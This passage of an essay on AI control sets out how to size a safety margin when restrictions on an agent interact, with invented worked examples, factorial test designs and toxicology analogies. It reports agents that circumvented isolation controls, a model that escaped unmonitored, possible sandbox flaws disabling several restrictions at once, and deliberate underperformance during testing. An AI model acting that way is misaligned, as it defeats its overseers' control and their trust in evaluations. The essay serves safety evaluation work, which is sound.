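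Language models can save memory in a similar way by taking notes. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a small model trained to replace older text in its context window with notes. With at most 20,000 tokens in the window, its accuracy on questions about whole books rose from 36.9% to 67.8%, a gain of 222 Elo. The small model nearly matched one about 100 times larger. Shortening an agent's context window would therefore limit the agent less if it could take good notes.

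A long context may not always replace notes, however. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on related tasks spread over several sessions. Agents that actively managed their memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while agents that relied on a long context alone completed about 45%. Neither result shows how the effects of notes and context length interact. Measuring that would require testing agents with and without notes at several context lengths, and full results of this kind are hard to find.

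In *RPMS* (2026), an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B completed 36% of 134 simulated household tasks with no added help, 51% with a set of rules, and 60% with both rules and a stored memory. An evaluator with only these three results could not tell whether the effects of rules and memory add up, because the result for memory without rules is missing. If that result were about 45%, the effects would be additive in both Elo and percentage points. A lower figure would make rules and memory complements, and a higher one would make them substitutes.

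### What carries over from games

Substitutes, complements and crossover interactions occur in both games and agents. But the size of an interaction in a game is almost useless for predicting its size in an agent, for several reasons.

No single Elo loss describes the effect of removing an agent's tools, because the effect depends on the task. Games provide a common scale for such losses. A chess engine can play the same opponent with and without a rook, and its rating also predicts how it will do against others. Agents face tasks instead of opponents, and tasks differ from one another far more than opponents do. *Proof of Time* (2026) tested how well agents judge scientific work, with and without tools. Tools raised accuracy from near zero to about two-thirds on questions about academic faculty, but on questions about the best results in a field, accuracy was close to the ceiling with or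 without them.

A restriction can also look useless because the agent has another resource that makes up for it. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) evaluated 288 runs by two coding agents on 17 real tasks and found that files with background information about the software made no measurable difference to whether the code was correct. The study's explanation is that the agents' mistakes came from poor programming rather than missing knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the agents could get the same information by reading the software itself. If so, withholding the files might greatly hinder an agent with limited access to the code.

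The choice of budget is a further problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, points out that an agent's score depends on how much the evaluator spends on running it. Evaluators often report the score at which extra spending stops helping, but some agents may never reach such a point. Evaluators could instead choose a target score and measure the spending needed to reach it, much as a handicap in chess or Go measures what is needed to restore a certain result. On this scale, losing the statistical tools in *Causal Discovery Bench* is equivalent to cutting the budget more than 125-fold. The method fails if no amount of spending reaches the target.

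Chess engines can also play opponents of similar strength, which keeps their scores in the middle of the range, but agents often score near 0% or 100%. When Anand and colleagues ran a very small language model on 256 of their tasks, it completed none, which is compatible with any true success rate up to about 1%. The result doesn't show whether memory or the number of options mattered. At the other end, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the right variables every time in one of the *Causal Discovery Bench* comparisons. An evaluator would need harder tasks to measure how much a milder restriction lowers such a model's score, and the effect on those tasks might differ from the effect on the original ones.

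Noise makes this worse, because repeating an agent's run takes far more computation than playing another fast game of chess. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Passos Renor, 2026) tested whether a small coding agent does better if a program reminds it of its last finding after earlier text has dropped out of its context. The reminder made no measurable difference on 98 tasks. But when the agent ran each task twice without the reminder, 19% of the tasks succeeded once and failed once, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 12 percentage points or more. Detecting an interaction of that size would take roughly four times as many runs in total.

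Finally, an agent that loses a resource may find a substitute, such as running code instead of searching or writing notes instead of remembering. In a game, the rules fix what a player loses with a missing piece. In *MADE* (2026), an agent that searched for new materials did better without a tool for ranking candidates, perhaps because the rankings had misled it. A measured loss is therefore specific to an agent's prompt, training and remaining tools. Stockfish and Leela differed by nearly 800 Elo without a queen even though both played by the same rules, and an agent with access to a real computer network has far more room to adapt.

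## Setting a safety margin when restrictions interact

AI companies already leave room for error when they judge how dangerous a model is. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm unless safeguards prevent it, and they try to strengthen the safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. The distance they keep from a threshold is a buffer. A control margin is a similar distance for a system under restrictions, so its size also depends on how much the restrictions achieve together.

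### How companies size their buffers

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer and set aside 1% of compute for bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. The company explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer confidently. A 2025 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, and does not require a specific distance from the thresholds.

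Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The buffer had to cover what a model might gain between tests. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn the company if a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. The company can move these thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up, but its account of how it assesses risk does not quantify the buffer.

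OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a score above a threshold suggests that a model may have reached a dangerous level, and a group of senior staff then decides whether it has or asks for more evidence. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise this framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same month, describes OpenAI's cautious decision to impose its strictest security on a model called Astra because the model *might* have reached the critical level for cyberattacks.

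These buffers mostly allow for progress between tests and for tests that only approximate the real danger. Estimating the joint effect of several restrictions adds another source of error, and the companies' main provisions on safeguards include no formula for it. Anthropic expects the case against sabotage by an AI system to rest eventually on "some combination" of compartmentalisation, capability tests, monitoring and evidence about how the model behaves. Google DeepMind wants mitigations assessed "holistically". OpenAI sets a separate efficacy threshold for each safeguard and has the same group of staff judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. Four safeguards could each meet their threshold and still overlap so much that together they achieve little more than one.

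One fair reason to leave the safety margin to judgement is that training, isolation and monitoring have no obvious common scale. Good training makes a model less willing to do harm, isolation makes it less able to, and monitoring helps people to stop it. OpenAI calls them "reinforcing", but its August statement contains no measurements of how they combine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes structured arguments about risk, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, and reports that the company is still writing a framework for them. The company's November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, presents alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as defence in depth. Restrictions on a single task are an easier case, because the evaluator can measure all of them by the same success rate.

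### Abilities that the tests failed to bring out

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can through better prompts, tools and training. A poorly elicited model looks safer than it is, so companies commonly promise to test for full ability, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They can't know that they have succeeded. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans either to overcome the underperformance or to use a conservative upper bound.

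The most detailed guidance comes from METR (2024), which sorts an agent's failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure, such as an ethical refusal or a bug that cuts off the agent's instructions, has a simple fix that works on nearly all tasks. Evaluators should repair such failures or count the runs as successes. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point, still counts as a failure if honest efforts on practice tasks don't fix it. Trade-offs fall in between, because a fix for one task may do harm on another. For example, checking every step reduces mistakes but may use up the agent's tokens. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR suggests checking this later by having another team try to do better. It had not carried out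 a full evaluation in this way and calls its recommendations "reasoned guesses".

Two of METR's examples of spurious failures matter especially for restricted systems: an agent that keeps trying to use a tool it doesn't have, and a sandbox that is accidentally tighter than intended. If an agent wastes half its steps calling a search engine that the developer has removed, much of the measured loss in capability may disappear after a little training. An evaluator therefore has to elicit the agent's abilities separately under the restrictions, since effort spent on the unrestricted agent may raise only the unrestricted score and make the restrictions look stronger than they are.

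In a companion report, METR (2024) proposes a further margin for improvements made after the tests, either by the developer or by outsiders who steal the model. A thief could also remove most restrictions by giving the model any budget and any tools, so a control margin covers only the copies that the developer runs. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that training a model on human demonstrations may not reveal its full ability if it would do better with a strategy no human would use.

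The UK's AI Security Institute has no release threshold of its own because it tests other organisations' models. However, it found that agents solve steadily more cybersecurity tasks with each doubling of their token budget, which gives an idea of the size of the problem. If an attacker can use four times as many tokens as the evaluator, the test is two doublings short. METR's template for a company framework deals with such gaps by setting scores conservatively, because simple benchmarks only approximate dangerous abilities.

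### Four rules applied to one system

Suppose a developer wants to use an agent that must not be able to take over a certain kind of server. On a test version of this task, the unrestricted agent succeeds 76% of the time, which is +200 Elo relative to an even chance. The developer judges that the agent could take over such a server in practice if its success rate on the test reached 9.1%, or −400 Elo. The control margin is how many Elo points the restricted agent scores below that level.

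The developer plans four restrictions. All the numbers are invented.

| Restriction | Elo loss when imposed alone |
|---|---|
| Smaller token budget | 350 |
| No error messages | 400 |
| No web search | 50 |
| No stored documents | 50 |

Tokens and error messages are complements, because the agent needs tokens to try again and messages to learn what to change. Restricting both lowers the agent's rating by 450 Elo, 300 less than the sum of their separate effects. The web and the stored documents are substitutes, because either can supply the facts the agent needs. Removing both lowers the rating by 300 Elo, 200 more than the sum of their separate effects. There are no other interactions, so all four restrictions together lower the rating by 450 + 300 = 750 Elo, to −550. The evaluator doesn't know these effects in advance and could use any of four rules to estimate the margin.

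| Rule | Set-ups tested | Estimated rating | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the separate losses | 5 | −650 | 250 |
| Count only the largest loss | 5 | −200 | −200 |
| Measure the full combination | 1 | −550 | 150 |
| Measure it again with restrictions removed | 7 | −550 if all hold, −100 in the worst case tested | 150 if all hold, −300 in the worst case tested |

Adding the losses overstates the margin by 100 Elo. Adding makes most sense early on, when a developer is deciding which of many possible restrictions to examine more closely. It needs few set-ups, and the developer can reuse the results for a different selection of restrictions. If the evaluator has good reason to think the restricted resources are substitutes, the sum is also a cautious estimate. But a developer who used these separate tests to choose restrictions would probably drop the two that each lower the agent's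 rating by 50 Elo, even though together they lower it by 300.

Counting only the largest loss underestimates the combined effect of the restrictions. It gives an estimated success rate of 24%, while the true rate is 4.0%, so the developer would reject a combination that meets the limit as long as every restriction holds. The rule suits a developer who knows almost nothing about the interactions and can accept being too strict. If everyone agrees on which restriction is the strongest, it also requires testing only two set-ups. However, the rule is safe only if adding a restriction never helps the system. When Leela played without its queen, removing its better search method and cutting its computation together weakened it less than removing the search method alone, so the largest single loss overestimated the combined loss.

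Measuring the system under all the restrictions at once needs only one set-up and no theory of how losses add up. The result includes every interaction, even a crossover, and the test uses the same combination the developer will run. This is the best of the four rules if the restrictions are sure to hold and the system will not change. However, it takes many runs, because the evaluator has to measure a low success rate, and it doesn't show which restrictions are responsible for that low rate.

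Under the last rule, the evaluator starts with the full combination of restrictions and tests what happens when parts of it fail, lifting each restriction in turn and then each pair that could plausibly fail together. Suppose the developer sets the token budget and the error messages in one configuration file, and controls web access and documents through one permission system. The evaluator then tests seven set-ups, made up of the full combination, four with one restriction lifted, and two with a pair lifted.

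| Restriction that fails | Success rate | Margin in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 150 |
| Smaller token budget | 5.3% | 100 |
| No error messages | 7.0% | 50 |
| No web search | 15.1% | −100 |
| No stored documents | 15.1% | −100 |
| Token budget and error messages | 36.0% | −300 |
| Web search and stored documents | 19.2% | −150 |

The token limit and the block on error messages reduce the agent's success rate the most when applied alone. The developer could still lose either one and keep a positive margin, because their effects largely overlap. The margin depends on the other two restrictions, which seemed to have almost no effect alone. If either of those fails, the success rate rises well above the allowed maximum.

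The developer now has to decide which failures the margin must allow for. Operators of electricity grids commonly plan for the loss of any one major component, and a developer could likewise require the margin to stay positive after any one restriction fails. This system doesn't meet that standard. One remedy is to add a second, separate block on web access and another on the documents, then test the system again. With a similar aim, OpenAI has designed the network controls for its research computers so that one compromised component is not enough to give access to the internet.

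This rule is worth the extra testing when restrictions can fail and the harm would be serious. The extra set-ups need fewer runs each, because lifting a restriction raises the success rate and makes it easier to measure. About 120 runs at a success rate of 15.1% give the same precision in Elo as 400 runs at 4.0%. Elicitation may take more work than the runs, since the agent may need different prompts or training in each set-up. Testing all six pairs instead of two would bring the total to eleven set-ups.

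### Sixteen combinations, or eight

A full factorial experiment on four on-off restrictions has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 set-ups, which is exactly enough to estimate the unrestricted agent's rating, four separate losses, six pairwise interactions, four interactions among three restrictions and one among all four. The six pairs in the example are

- token budget and error messages
- token budget and web search
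- token budget and stored documents
- error messages and web search
- error messages and stored documents
- web search and stored documents

The full experiment covers every pair of restrictions and uses its runs efficiently. The evaluator can calculate the interaction between the token budget and the error messages four times: with both other restrictions off, with only the first on, with only the second on, and with both on. If there are no interactions among three or more restrictions, the four calculations should give the same result, and averaging them roughly halves the standard error. With 100 runs per set-up, or 1,600 in total, the standard error of each pairwise interaction in the example would be about 51 Elo, so the true interactions of 300 and 200 Elo would stand out clearly.

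An evaluator who can't afford sixteen set-ups might test eight. The usual choice is to take all the combinations with an even number of restrictions: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. This half-size design estimates the separate effect of each restriction well, provided that there are no interactions among three restrictions. But it confounds the pairwise interactions, meaning that it measures two of them as a single total. The interaction between tokens and error messages is confounded with the one between the web and the documents. In the example, the evaluator would see

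300 − 200 = 100 Elo

and might conclude that the restrictions overlap slightly. In fact, one pair overlaps heavily and the other pair is much stronger than the sum of its parts. The four remaining pairwise interactions are also confounded in twos, such as tokens and web with messages and documents.

The other eight combinations, with one or three restrictions in force, have the same weakness in a different form. They give the difference between the two interactions:

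300 − (−200) = 500 Elo

The evaluator can work out both values from the sum and the difference, since (100 + 500) / 2 = 300 and (100 − 500) / 2 = −200. So it's reasonable to run one half first and add the other if the results matter. For a safety margin, the odd half may be better to run first. It contains each restriction alone and each set-up with one restriction lifted, so adding one test of the full combination covers everything in the removal rule except the pairs.

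With ten restrictions, even a design that tests only half the possible combinations needs 512 set-ups. The restrictions form 45 pairs, and the evaluator would have to choose which to test based on how the agent works. The highest priorities are pairs that restrict resources that do the same job and pairs that depend on the same piece of software.

### Using a cautious bound

An evaluator who reports the central estimate of a margin will overstate it about half the time, even with a perfect method. The evaluator can instead report a lower bound that the true margin is unlikely to fall below. Suppose the agent under all four restrictions succeeds in 16 of 400 runs. The observed rate is 4.0%, but with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 6.0%. A 6.0% rate corresponds to −478 Elo, so the cautious margin is 78 points instead of 150.

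With 4 successes in 100 runs, the observed rate is the same, but the 95% bound is about 8.9% and the margin shrinks to 4 points. The developer can therefore get a larger margin by testing more. This is a good incentive, because an evaluator who relies on central estimates gets no benefit from extra runs and may even gain from a lucky result in a small sample.

Predictions from separate losses are noisier than they look. If R₀ is the unrestricted agent's rating and R₁ to R₄ are its ratings under each restriction alone, adding the losses gives

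predicted rating = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ − 3R₀

The prediction triples any error in R₀. With 400 runs in each of the five set-ups, or 2,000 in all, the standard error of the prediction in the example is about 72 Elo. Testing the full combination directly gives a standard error of 44 Elo with only 400 runs in all.

A statistical bound also covers only the noise. The 95% bound on the margin from adding the losses is about 132 points, which happens to be below the true value of 150. With ten times as many runs, the bound would rise to about 212, above the true value, because more runs reduce the noise but not the error from adding the losses. A similar problem arises when an evaluator treats a finding of "no significant interaction" as proof that there is none. If the estimated interaction is zero with a standard error of 60 Elo, the restrictions could still overlap by 99 Elo. A cautious prediction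 for an untested combination would subtract those 99 points from the combined loss.

The more set-ups the evaluator tests, the more likely it is that at least one bound is wrong. With seven 95% bounds, that chance could be as high as 35%. Raising the confidence level of each to about 99.3% limits the chance to 5%, but the evaluator then needs more runs to get the same margin.

The allowance for poor elicitation comes on top of this. One way to choose it is to give a second team a fixed amount of time to improve the agent under the restrictions and see how far its rating rises. If such teams have typically gained 100 Elo, subtracting that from the cautious margin of 78 leaves −22, and the system fails even if all its restrictions hold. The figure of 100 is partly a guess, since the next team may find something better. But recording it separately, instead of using a single large buffer, lets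 other people see which part of the margin allows for chance and which for hidden ability, and challenge either.

### Restrictions that fail together

The removal tests measure how dangerous the agent is after a failure, but not how likely the failure is. A single cause, such as an expired certificate, a mistaken software update or a stolen administrator password, may make two restrictions fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It can happen even when the restrictions don't interact, meaning that with both in force they weaken the agent by exactly the sum of their separate effects.

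Suppose that each of two restrictions fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. Now suppose that a tenth of each restriction's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. The chance of losing both on a given day is then

0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² ≈ 0.11%

or about once in two and a half years. Reliability engineers use this calculation, the beta-factor model, when they assess backup systems in nuclear power stations. The shared tenth contributes over 90% of the risk, so making each restriction slightly more reliable would help much less than separating them.

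Interactions between restrictions determine which shared causes of failure matter most. In the example, the margin stays positive if either the token limit or the block on error messages fails, but falls to −300 if both do. Each restriction backs up the other, but only if they don't fail together. A shared cause adds less danger for the web and document restrictions, because the margin is already −100 after one fails and falls only to −150 after both do. The main risk there is that either one fails. If the developer can separate only one pair, the pair that shares the configuration file is probably the better choice, and the access controls need to be more reliable individually.

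The agent itself may be the common cause. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its agents have already circumvented controls meant to isolate them. A system that finds one flaw in its sandbox may be able to switch off several restrictions at once, and it may do so more often as it becomes more capable. A failure rate measured over years of ordinary faults would then be far too low. Removing shared services, as OpenAI reports doing in its research environment, reduces the number of places where one flaw can disable several restrictions.

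A wrong estimate of what a model can do is another shared cause of failure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model. Developers often use the same estimate to choose the isolation, the monitoring and the amount of testing, so an error in it can weaken all three. Separate passwords don't protect against such an error, but an independent evaluation might if the outside evaluators use their own tests.

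### What toxicologists mean by "no interaction"

People who assess chemical mixtures have worked on a similar problem for about a century. They can test chemicals one at a time, but people are exposed to many at once, and there are far too many mixtures to test. They have two rival definitions of what it means for chemicals not to interact.

The pharmacologist Siegfried Loewe proposed one of them in the 1920s. It treats two chemicals as if each were a diluted form of the other. Let D₁ be the dose of the first chemical that produces a certain effect by itself, and D₂ the dose of the second that does the same. Doses d₁ and d₂ taken together should produce that effect when

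d₁ / D₁ + d₂ / D₂ = 1

If the effects of two chemicals add, half an effective dose of one plus half an effective dose of the other should work as well as a full dose of either. If the mixture needs less than this, the chemicals are synergistic, and if it needs more, they are antagonistic.

Chester Bliss, a biologist, published the other definition in 1939. It assumes that the chemicals act independently, so that one has the same chance of harming an organism whether or not the other is present. If the first alone affects a share a of the organisms and the second a share b, both together should affect

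a + b − ab

If each kills 20%, the mixture should kill 36%, because 80% survive the first chemical and 80% of those survive the second.

The two definitions can disagree about the same data. Suppose that a full dose of a chemical kills 50% of insects and half a dose kills 20%. An experimenter divides a full dose into two halves, labels them as different chemicals and mixes them again. The mixture still kills 50%. There is no interaction under Loewe's definition, but the expected figure under Bliss's is 36%, so the chemical appears to be synergistic with itself. This counts against using Bliss's definition for chemicals that act in the same way, though it is natural for chemicals that act in different ways.

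Applied to restrictions, Bliss's definition amounts to multiplying success rates. In the invented system, the token limit alone leaves the agent with 39% of its successes, the block on error messages with 32%, and the other two restrictions with 93% each. Multiplying these shares by the original 76% predicts a success rate of 8.0% and a margin of 23 Elo. The true margin is 150, and adding the Elo losses gave 250. The same five test results can therefore predict a barely adequate margin or a comfortable one, depending on the definition of "no interaction".

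Loewe's definition needs doses, so it works well for limits that a developer can tighten by degrees but doesn't apply directly to an on-off restriction. Halving Obscuro's thinking time twice lowered its Elo rating by more than twice as much as halving it once. Under Loewe's definition this isn't an interaction, because the second halving is more of the same restriction. An evaluator can extend the definition to other restrictions by finding the cut in computation that does equal damage. If losing the web is as bad as halving computation twice, and losing the documents is as bad as halving it three times, losing both should be as bad as halving it five times. In the invented system, losing both would be worse than that, because either resource can replace the other.

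Chemical regulators have had to choose a default assumption. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally assumes that doses add up when chemicals act on the body in the same way, and uses independent action for chemicals that act differently. The European Food Safety Authority also starts from dose addition unless there is evidence against it. A common calculation, the hazard index, divides each exposure by the level considered safe for that chemical and adds the results. A person exposed to 50% of the safe level of one chemical and 60% of another has an index of 1.1. Because this is above 1, the combination warrants a closer look, although neither exposure would alone.

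Fixing a default definition in advance works well for AI restrictions too, because it stops an evaluator from choosing a definition after seeing which one gives the larger margin. Grouping chemicals by how they act also carries over. Restrictions that cut off the same kind of resource should be tested together, just as chemicals that damage the same organ should be assessed together. Loewe's definition is also a useful warning that several chemicals, each too weak to have a visible effect alone, can have one together, much like the blocks on the web and the documents.

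The cautious default for AI restrictions is to assume that they overlap until tests show otherwise. Regulators assume by default that the effects of chemicals in a mixture add up, which is often cautious because the combined effect is the harm, and overestimating it protects the public. The same assumption can be careless for a set of restrictions, since an evaluator who overestimates their combined protection puts the public at risk.

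Chemical mixtures also don't adapt, so a good measurement of one can remain useful for decades. An AI agent may find a way around a restriction, or its developer may train it to work with less, and its successor may need neither the web nor the documents. Such changes can alter how restrictions interact as well as how much each one reduces performance on its own, so an evaluator has to test the combination again after each change. OpenAI already requires a new assessment when significant new features or other changes in how it deploys a model make the old one no longer reasonably applicable. Lifting a restriction that lowered the rating by only 50 Elo on its own could be such a change.
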